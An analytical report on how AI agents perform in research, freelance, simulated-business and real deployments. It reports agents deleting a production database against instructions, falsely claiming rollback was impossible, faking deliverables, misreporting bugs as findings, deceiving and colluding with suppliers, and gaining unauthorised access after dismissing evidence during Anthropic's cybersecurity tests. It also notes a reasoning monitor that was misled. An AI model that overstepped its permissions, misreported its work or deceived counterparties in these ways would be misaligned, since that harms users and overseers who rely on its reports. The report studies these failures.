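Both papers still got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

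The agents had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rejected proof in the mathematics batch was only one of 4,000 attempts, but each agent here had a single project, so a rejection helped only if the agent started again.

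Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than producing it. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures. One difference was that Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Nobody has published the same test with Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results cover only models from mid-2026.

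Sol inflated its results in Epoch AI's test, but in the study by Kirgis and colleagues it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. With so few runs, this difference could be chance. Having a single number to beat could also have led Sol to search for a favourable result in Epoch AI's test.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 paid projects, collected mostly from freelancers who had completed them for clients. One project is to redesign an engagement ring as a 3D model, and another is to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care firm. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and three people compare the two results and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

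In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5% on projects. By mid-2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise came from better harnesses. In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise its work.

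The early failures were often easy to spot. In 2025, 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. Later failures took more effort to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that looked like a view of its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Someone had to open the 3D file to discover that the actual model was crude and misshapen.

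The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the grading and ran into exactly this problem. It built an AI judge and tuned it until its pass rate on older models matched the human one. On newer models the judge was much too lenient:

| Model | Projects people accepted | Projects the AI judge accepted | Minimum share of the judge's passes that were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
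| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge passed everything people accepted, the best case for the judge. A business that sent clients whatever this judge approved would have delivered mostly unacceptable work. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose an agent but not decide whether a particular job is acceptable.

Each grader spent about 11 minutes on a project, so three graders together spent around 34 minutes, or 5% of the time the median project took to complete. But they could compare the agent's work with the professional's finished version. A business that uses an agent instead of a freelancer won't have that version, so its check will probably take longer or catch fewer errors.

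The graders' agreement rate of 94.4% is also less impressive than it sounds, because almost every project failed. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree on about 94% of them. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

### What the other 58.7% means for a business

On 58.7% of projects, Fable 5.2 didn't produce work that graders thought a client would accept in place of the professional's. A company that gives it similar projects and uses the results without checking them should expect most of the work to fall short.

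The figure doesn't measure harm. A client who builds from a wrong floor plan may lose much more than one who rejects an animation and loses some time, but the index counts each case as one failure. Some of the rejected work may still be useful, since it may need only a small correction. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best agents met 65% of the requirements on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. They still count this as failure, because a person has to find and fix each mistake.

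One of those mistakes would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. However, Epoch AI now partly automates simple charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right the first time and a colleague can check at a glance. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models didn't meet the staff standard either.

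The 58.7% isn't the failure rate for any particular company's work, because the projects lean heavily towards design, video and 3D modelling and leave out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. With only 240 projects, the figure also has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

Giving agents shorter jobs doesn't seem to make them more likely to succeed. Their success rate on the index stays flat or rises slightly with the time a project took the professional, whereas on METR's software tasks it falls as tasks get longer. In mid-2026, agents still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

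Suppose a company gives every project to the agent first and pays a freelancer $200 when the agent fails. At the agent's 41.3% success rate, this saves money only if running the agent and checking its work costs less than 41.3% of $200, or about $83 per project. At the 2025 success rate, the limit was $5. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project in its mid-2026 tests, so a run that used the full amount would lose money on a $200 project even if checking were free. On a project at the average price of $633, the limit is $261, which leaves room for a careful check. These limits assume that the check catches every failure and that the delay costs nothing.

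### The cost and speed of checking

The number of cases in each trial roughly indicates how much work it took to check the results. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because grading took experts days. The 11 staff tasks come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Trial | Cases | How people or programs checked the work | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics release | about 4,000 | Proof code for 45% of papers, specialists for the rest | Solutions or progress on 9% |
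| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Three people, about 11 minutes each | 41.3% accepted |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 11 | The standards Epoch AI applies to its staff | 65% of requirements in October |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | Authors of the original papers, over days | Both rejected |
| Epoch AI's training method | 1 | Researchers re-examined every result | 15% of the human gain |

Agents succeed less often in mathematics than in freelance work because solving an open problem is much harder than designing a logo. Success rates don't follow the effort needed to check results, but that effort determines how much work a failure wastes, and therefore how often an agent can fail and still be worth using.

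Easy checks also make agents simpler to train and affect which successes become public. *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems, includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify. People who read mainly about such results will expect too much of agents on problems whose solutions are harder to check.

Better models will fail less often, but each remaining failure may take longer to find. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to check for. A company that cuts its checking in proportion to the failure rate could then miss a larger share of the remaining failures.

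The speed of a check matters as well as its price, because an agent can act many times before a slow result arrives. An ARC-AGI-3 game gives feedback after every move. The contract agent can search an insolvency register in minutes, but it may not learn for nine months that a new foundry's castings are brittle. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects from the Remote Labor Index if their results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an agent can choose a foundry well.

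## Simulated business decisions

A simulation can cover nine months of business in minutes, so researchers can quickly see how an agent's decisions turn out, such as its choice of foundry. They can also rerun the same year with a different model or without a recession. However, the simulation's designers have to invent the market, and an agent can succeed or fail because of a quirk in its rules.

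### EnterpriseArena: eleven years as finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The firm starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. The economy follows real data from January 2015 to December 2025, with the dates removed so an agent can't recognise the pandemic and plan for it.

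Each month the agent can request information up to 20 times. It can check the bank balance, read the firm's records, look up market data, or run a cash forecast. It then either closes the books, tries to raise money, or passes. Closing the books is the only way to get accurate accounts, so the agent can't get them and try to raise money in the same month.

Raising money is slow. Investors may refuse, and each successful sale of shares multiplies the chance of the next one by 0.75. If they agree, the firm receives 70% to 100% of what it asked for, after a delay of one to six months, each equally likely. This means that

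chance that approved money arrives within m months = m / 6

An agent that asks investors for money with three months of cash left has only a 50% chance of getting it in time, even if they agree. It has to ask while the firm still looks healthy, just as the contract agent would have to find a second foundry before the first one fails.

The score of a surviving firm is

score = 5 × revenue over the last year + cash − $5,000 × number of information requests

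Information is cheap relative to the scores in the simulation. Checking the bank balance every month for eleven years would cost $660,000, less than 0.5% of the $152.2 million that the two human experts who played it scored on average.

### Who survived

Han and colleagues report that only 16% of runs by 11 models survived all 132 months, and five of the models had no surviving runs. Both experts, finance professionals with more than 8 and more than 14 years' experience, survived all 132 months. The table shows the experts and six of the models.

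| Player | Runs that survived | Average score | Months spent closing the books | Months passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | $152.2M | 94.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8M | 28.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50% | $26.1M | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $29.2M | 9.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $20.0M | 26.4% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $16.0M | 0.0% | 94.8% |
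| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $0 | 0.6% | 99.1% |

The two experts closed the books almost every month and built up a large cash reserve in the first 20 months. Their averages and standard deviations imply that one raised about $110 million by selling shares and borrowed nothing, while the other raised about $304 million, half of it debt. Most agents built no comparable reserve, and most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened.

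In the first month of one run, GPT-5.4 made nine requests for information and spotted the main danger, which was that operations had produced only $170,000 in cash over the previous year while loan growth had used up $52.1 million. It then ran a forecast with the default assumptions that showed cash doubling, so it dropped the concern and passed in each of the next 26 months without looking at the accounts again. By month 58 it was no longer checking the bank balance, and it described the firm's cash as healthy at $6.3 million, which was the previous month's figure. The firm had $550,000 left and went bankrupt a month later.

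Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger relative of the 9B model, failed sooner. In 34 months it ran 45 forecasts and looked up market data 46 times, but it checked the bank balance only nine times and never opened the firm's records. The forecasts couldn't correct its plan because the tool uses whatever growth rate the agent enters. Qwen entered 3% while the loan book was shrinking, so each forecast seemed to confirm that the firm was doing well. It first asked investors for money in month 33, when it had $261,000 left.

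Han and colleagues attribute the failures to an inability to anticipate the downturn, but in these two runs the trouble started earlier. Qwen's firm ran out of money around month 33, and GPT-5.4's fell to $1.9 million in month 34 before recovering for a while. At least in GPT-5.4's case, the downturn hit a firm that had already come close to bankruptcy and still hadn't built up a reserve.

### How much weight the results can bear

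The average survival rate in the paper's results table is 26%, not 16%, because it includes the human experts. The 11 models alone average 19%. The ten models other than Gemini-3.1-Pro survived 8 of 50 runs, which matches the 16% figure. Gemini's 50% survival rate is impossible with five runs, but its scores are consistent with two runs if it survived one of them.

Five runs give little information about any one model. A model with a 30% chance of surviving each run would still fail all five 17% of the time, so the models on 0% may be no worse than those on 20%. In the most surprising result, Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs, while a model 44 times its size survived one. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. But Qwen3.5-9B also did far better than the other ten models combined, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

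It may have done well simply because it kept asking for money. It made its first request by month 3, to "grow the portfolio aggressively", and about three quarters of its requests failed. In this simulator, asking early helps even when the reason has nothing to do with a downturn.

The scoring rule favours this habit. It adds the firm's cash to the score but doesn't subtract debts or penalise shareholder dilution, so a dollar from an investor counts as much as a dollar of profit. About 90% of the experts' average score was cash. EnterpriseArena is therefore a good test of whether an agent builds a reserve in time, but not of whether it runs a lender well.

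The comparison with people is also a little unfair because the harness erases the agent's conversation every month and keeps only the notes the agent saved, while the experts could remember the whole game. Displaying the current bank balance in every prompt might have prevented GPT-5.4's mistake in month 58. Every run uses the same firm and the same economic history, including the same downturn, so the results are weak evidence about how agents would handle other downturns.

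### More runs, and a written procedure

A Google-led team has since run the simulation far more often, with 50 runs for each of four models (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Procedural Graphs*). Their version has crises at months 32, 59 and 112 and allows only one pending request for money. Han and colleagues don't mention these rules, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

| Model | Runs that survived | Information requests per month | Money raised per run |
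|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 0.13 | $152.1M |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% | 0.47 | $27.2M |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 0.89 | $21.8M |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 18.94 | $0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's survival rate was 50% across two runs and 6% across fifty runs. Gathering more information didn't guarantee survival, since Gemini 3.5 Flash made almost 19 requests a month and never raised any money. The last column exaggerates the link between fundraising and survival, because a firm that lasts longer has more time to raise money.

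In one run, Grok 4.1 Fast's simulated firm failed soon after the agent misjudged how long its cash would last. In month 31 the firm had $14.2 million, after losing $7.4 million in a month. At that rate the money would last less than two months, but the agent said it would last indefinitely and saw "no bankruptcy risk". It asked for $20 million in month 32. In month 33, with $683,000 left, it also tried to borrow, but the simulator rejected the request because the first one was still pending. Another agent, which relied on summaries of its earlier work, planned to raise $18 million but asked for only $18.

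Lu and colleagues then had a model study earlier runs and write a procedure from them, with steps such as forecasting cash before deciding whether to raise money. With this guidance, the survival rate rose by 14 percentage points for Sonnet and Grok and by 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stayed at zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a separate test with 20 runs, a procedure revised over up to ten rounds raised Flash's survival rate from 0% to 85%.

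That is a large improvement without any change to the model, and it suggests that a company could prevent many such failures by writing down when to seek funding. But the procedure came from runs in the same simulator with the same schedule of crises, so it may not help with other kinds of crisis.

### From a failed vending machine to a profitable one

*Vending-Bench* (2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to stock and run. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent found that it couldn't put products into the machine. It treated this as a critical system failure, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and wrote to an imaginary executive team about the imminent collapse of the business. It then announced that the business had closed, but the simulation has no way to close it, so the fees continued. The agent responded with an emergency complaint about "unauthorized fees".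 Each step made sense if the previous one was right, but the agent never reconsidered whether the original problem was just a stocking problem.

Current models rarely fail this badly. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' harder version of its test, an agent starts with $500 and runs the vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the new version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which made less than the older Opus 5.

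Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra earned. This figure was calculated, not earned by a human player, so it doesn't measure how far agents are behind people.

A newer model doesn't always do better. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on a vending-machine benchmark. It suspected it was in a test and remembered details from the benchmark's paper. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the low score, but a model that thinks its suppliers are fictional may treat them differently from real ones.

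### Agents against simple rules

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The agents set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with business customers, while competitors improved and customers' tastes drifted. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million.

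| Player | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of rules | $15.8M | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6M | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3M | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4M | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4M | 0 of 3 |

The fixed rules, which used no AI, kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted computing capacity to recent demand. They barely responded to change, yet they beat every agent in a market designed to keep changing. However, Chen and colleagues tested many versions of the rules in the simulator and chose the best, while each agent had to learn the market as it went. The rules' score therefore shows how much it helps to know the market beforehand.

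Change made the task harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor. The harness also affected performance. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' commercial programming tools, than in a minimal harness built for the test. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' instructions steer the models towards software engineering.

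More recent models have beaten simple rules in another simulation. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026), eight models each ran a coffee roaster for 90 days, trading with five other firms run by AI. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, compared with $3,163 for a rule-based roaster. Three models earned less than the rule-based roaster. This is good evidence that the best agents can now run a small trading business profitably, but CoffeeBench gives them more warning of change. It announces the supply shock and the dates of a festival, and it forecasts unusual weather three days ahead. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for every restocking visit, four of five did worse than a rule for controlling inventory.

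A good result in one simulated market may not carry over to another. In *ERPBench* (2026), DeepSeek's model led when each firm operated alone, but Google's Gemini led when the models competed. *FM-Bench* (2026), in which models manage a club for 20 years, reports that different models would have ranked at the top in a shorter game. Scores for four of its 15 models also varied by more than 20 points across three runs. A company that tests agents only over a quiet quarter could therefore choose the wrong one for harder conditions.

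### Giving up profit now to prepare for later

The difficulty with change appeared in one of the first experiments with an AI chief executive. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a test, reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2024, in which GPT-4o ran a simulated car company. Entrepreneur and heise online's *AI as boss* both give the number of human players as 344, and heise online describes them as students from Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank. The aim was to maximise the company's market value while avoiding dismissal by a virtual board for as long as possible.

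In a simulation of running a car company, GPT-4o did better than people on profit and market share, but it did poorly at handling unpredictable shocks and keeping its job. The experiment tested one model, which is now very old, in a game designed by the researchers' own start-up. Few of the human players had run a comparable business. This early result can't support general claims about AI and human executives.

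*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It compared 34 models with 249 MBA students on a teaching game about a battery manufacturer. The player divides a research budget between an established battery, which brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology that earns little at first. Around the fourth of eight years, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery. The new technology can then take over, but only if the player has been funding it for several years.

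Some models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the students' average. Later, generally more capable models, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than both those earlier models and the students' average. They made high profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one.

Whether this counts as failure depends partly on the score, which gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final sales of the new battery. The game doesn't tell players which of these to pursue, so a model that concentrated on profit may have chosen a different goal rather than misjudged the future. An agent told only to run the business well might make the same choice, which would still be a problem for a company. The contract agent, for example, could save money every month by relying on one cheap foundry, then have no supplier when it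 closes. Telling the agent how much profit the company will give up for a second supplier would remove some of the ambiguity.

### What simulated companies leave out

Simulations are most useful for comparing an agent's behaviour under different conditions. They can show whether it raises money before it needs to, what it does when a competitor appears, and which early decision led to bankruptcy. They can't give the probability that it would bankrupt a real company, because that depends on how often each kind of trouble occurs and how everyone else responds.

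These simulations largely omit legal consequences. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their simulated suppliers. Opus invented price histories, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then undercut it. In CoffeeBench, GPT-6 Astra responded to a revenue target by proposing that two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. Sonnet 5.5 always refused such proposals, but other models often accepted them. Real companies that did these things could face lawsuits or prosecution, so a high score may include profits that a real company couldn't keep.

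Simulated suppliers can also be too easy to persuade. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays its suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. They instead calculate most outcomes in CEO-Bench from fixed formulas, which avoids the problem but leaves out much of what happens in a negotiation. Customers are also more dependable in simulations than in real markets. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model with the smallest losses made no sales.

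Company politics hardly appears in these simulations either. The expert who raised about $110 million in shares for EnterpriseArena's lender did not have to convince a board. At the starting share price, the new shares would have left the original owners with less than half the company, and real owners might well have refused. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) criticises most tests of strategy for leaving out hierarchy and differences in what people know. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a real finance chief works with a board and department heads.

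Those colleagues can stop a bad plan as well as hinder a good one. GPT-5.4 let a lender run out of money while describing its cash as healthy. In most companies, an accountant would have noticed within weeks. EnterpriseArena therefore probably overstates the damage this agent would do in a company where people still read the accounts. It is probably more accurate for a company where agents do that job too.

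## Deployed agents: incidents, usage records and surveys

In a real company, the damage from an agent's mistake depends on what the agent has permission to change and how quickly somebody notices. Several people and companies have described incidents in enough detail to show both.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted his production database, which holds an application's live data.

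An instruction only makes some of an agent's actions less likely, while the harness determines which actions are possible. Lemkin had assumed that an instruction would limit what the agent could do, but Replit's harness let an agent doing development work write to the production database. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this "should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund.

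The data survived, although the agent had told Lemkin that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", according to LatestLY. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false report and started rebuilding his data from scratch, the report could have done him more harm than the deletion did.

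Fortune (2025) lists Replit's fixes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a planning mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code. Separating the databases is probably the most useful fix because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". This explanation deserves little weight, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback, and a model can give a plausible but false account of its own mistakes.

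### An Amazon disruption and a deleted inbox

An incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is harder to reconstruct. ICAEW, an accountancy body, describes a February 2026 *Financial Times* report about a disruption the previous December. An engineer reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, try to fix a problem by itself without the required permissions. Kiro's changes then disrupted a service for examining cloud costs.

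The mistake seems to have been assuming that an agent repairing a fault couldn't make things worse. Regardless of who lacked the permissions, Kiro could change a live service without the approval it should have had. But this account retells a newspaper report, so it is much weaker evidence than the Replit case, where both the customer and the chief executive wrote publicly about what happened. It isn't reliable enough to establish details such as how Amazon restored the service.

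ICAEW's other example is smaller but more informative about distribution shift. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, set up an agent called OpenClaw to manage her email and tested it on a dummy inbox. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting her email, and she had to switch off her Mac to stop it.

Yue says the agent lost her original instruction because the real inbox was too big. A long task can push earlier text out of a model's context. Only the amount of email had changed since the test. A company could make the same mistake by testing the contract agent on 20 contracts and then giving it 2,000.

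The harness also let the agent delete email without requiring confirmation. Yue limited the damage only because she was watching. She called it a "rookie mistake", but it is easy to make because starting with a small test is sensible.

### Test agents that discounted the evidence

The most detailed account of a failed assumption is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

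The models encountered plenty of evidence that the systems were real. An internal research model spent a long time checking and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but this may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

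Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and clearer evidence to the contrary had little effect on its actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to identify the system as real when Anthropic showed them the same tool outputs without the earlier context. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but it did so badly during the task. Similarly, in most of the 95 failed benchmark runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents didn't act on evidence of their own errors.

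Anthropic first disclosed the incidents in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. This change affects the choice of remedy, because telling an agent the truth can correct an honest mistake but may not help much if the agent explains the truth away.

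Anthropic took months to find all the incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of them, so it didn't find a case from January 2026 until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic notified the affected organisations, made its test environments more secure and added monitoring.

One of the new monitors reads a model's reasoning after the event. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. This is a common-cause error, in which one mistaken assumption makes both the agent and the check fail. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

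Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions. A contract agent also needs outside connections to do its job.

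These incidents don't show that office agents are likely to attack anyone, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to break into anything. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But a business agent could make the same underlying mistake. Claude Fable 5.2 assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy in a vending simulation was a set-up, and an agent that assumed the same about a real insolvency notice might pay a deposit anyway.

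### Anthropic's office shop

Incident reports leave out the days when nothing went wrong. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs instead observed an agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as it ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the company's chat system, while people did the physical work.

The shop lost money. The agent turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

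The agent wrongly assumed that a good shopkeeper should agree to reasonable-sounding requests. It had permission to set prices and grant discounts, so each concession cost money immediately. In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models and made the agent check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The shop then mostly stopped losing money, but because the model and the procedures changed together, it is hard to say which helped more.

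The trial covered only one shop using an old model, and many of the customers were AI company employees who enjoyed testing the model's limits and asked for tungsten more often than ordinary customers would. It is still useful because observers could see missed sales and bad prices, which nobody would normally report as AI incidents.

### How long agents work before a person steps in

Two studies describe ordinary use. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy examined individual tool calls by its customers' agents and, separately, sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) combines interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 people who build them. The paper's main results cover 86 systems in pilot or full use.

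| | Anthropic | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | April to November 2025 |
| Work before a stop or human intervention | Median of about 45 seconds | At most 10 steps in 68% of systems, and fewer than 5 in 47% |
| Longest runs | One turn in 1,000 lasted over 45 minutes | Not reported by time |
| Main kinds of work | Software, nearly 50% of tool calls | Technology 48%, finance 44%, corporate services 42% |

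A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, whether it has finished, asked a question or been interrupted, so a 45-second turn may just be a short job. The percentages in the last row also measure different things. Anthropic counted actions, so a programming agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times. Pan and colleagues let respondents put one system in several categories.

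The longest Claude Code turns, which matter most for risk, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median barely changed, so a manager looking only at typical use would have missed the trend. By comparison, the test runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

Claude Code users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible for programmers, who can test the result, but it isn't evidence that the same approach would work for supplier contracts.

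On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but says it may not be asking at the right moments. Among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages may be lower.

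A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people up to April 2026. The sample is large, but it comes from only one company's programming tool.

Pan and colleagues found that companies often make their agents reliable by restricting what they can do. In 16 of the 20 case studies, people had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in computer systems but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Some teams kept an older model running because a newer one broke their workflow.

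Short runs also give an agent fewer chances to make an error, so a good record on 10-step runs is weak evidence that it can safely run for 50 steps.

The sample favours successful projects. Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network and excluded survey responses about systems that hadn't reached the pilot stage. Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps, so the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if they were a random sample. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

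They also found that many companies have no quick way to tell whether their agent was right. Three quarters of the case-study teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. The insurance team learned of some mistakes only later, from financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Failures at such a company could be increasing without anyone having counted them yet.

### What the 2026 surveys asked

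Surveys cover more companies than the incident reports do, and their results look alarming. Vendors paid for the three most relevant surveys, so the exact wording of the questions matters.

The research and consulting firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which sells security software for AI agents. TechInformed reports that 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. That figure combines the 29% of respondents who reported measurable impact and the 36% who reported a near miss.

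EMA doesn't break down the 29% by severity, so the figure could include both minor data exposures and serious financial losses. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* says the respondents' organisations were "deploying or evaluating" agents, so some may have had no agent in regular use. Most were based in North America, and 91% of respondents worked in technology functions. Technology staff may be more likely than a sales director to notice an access violation but less likely to notice a bad price.

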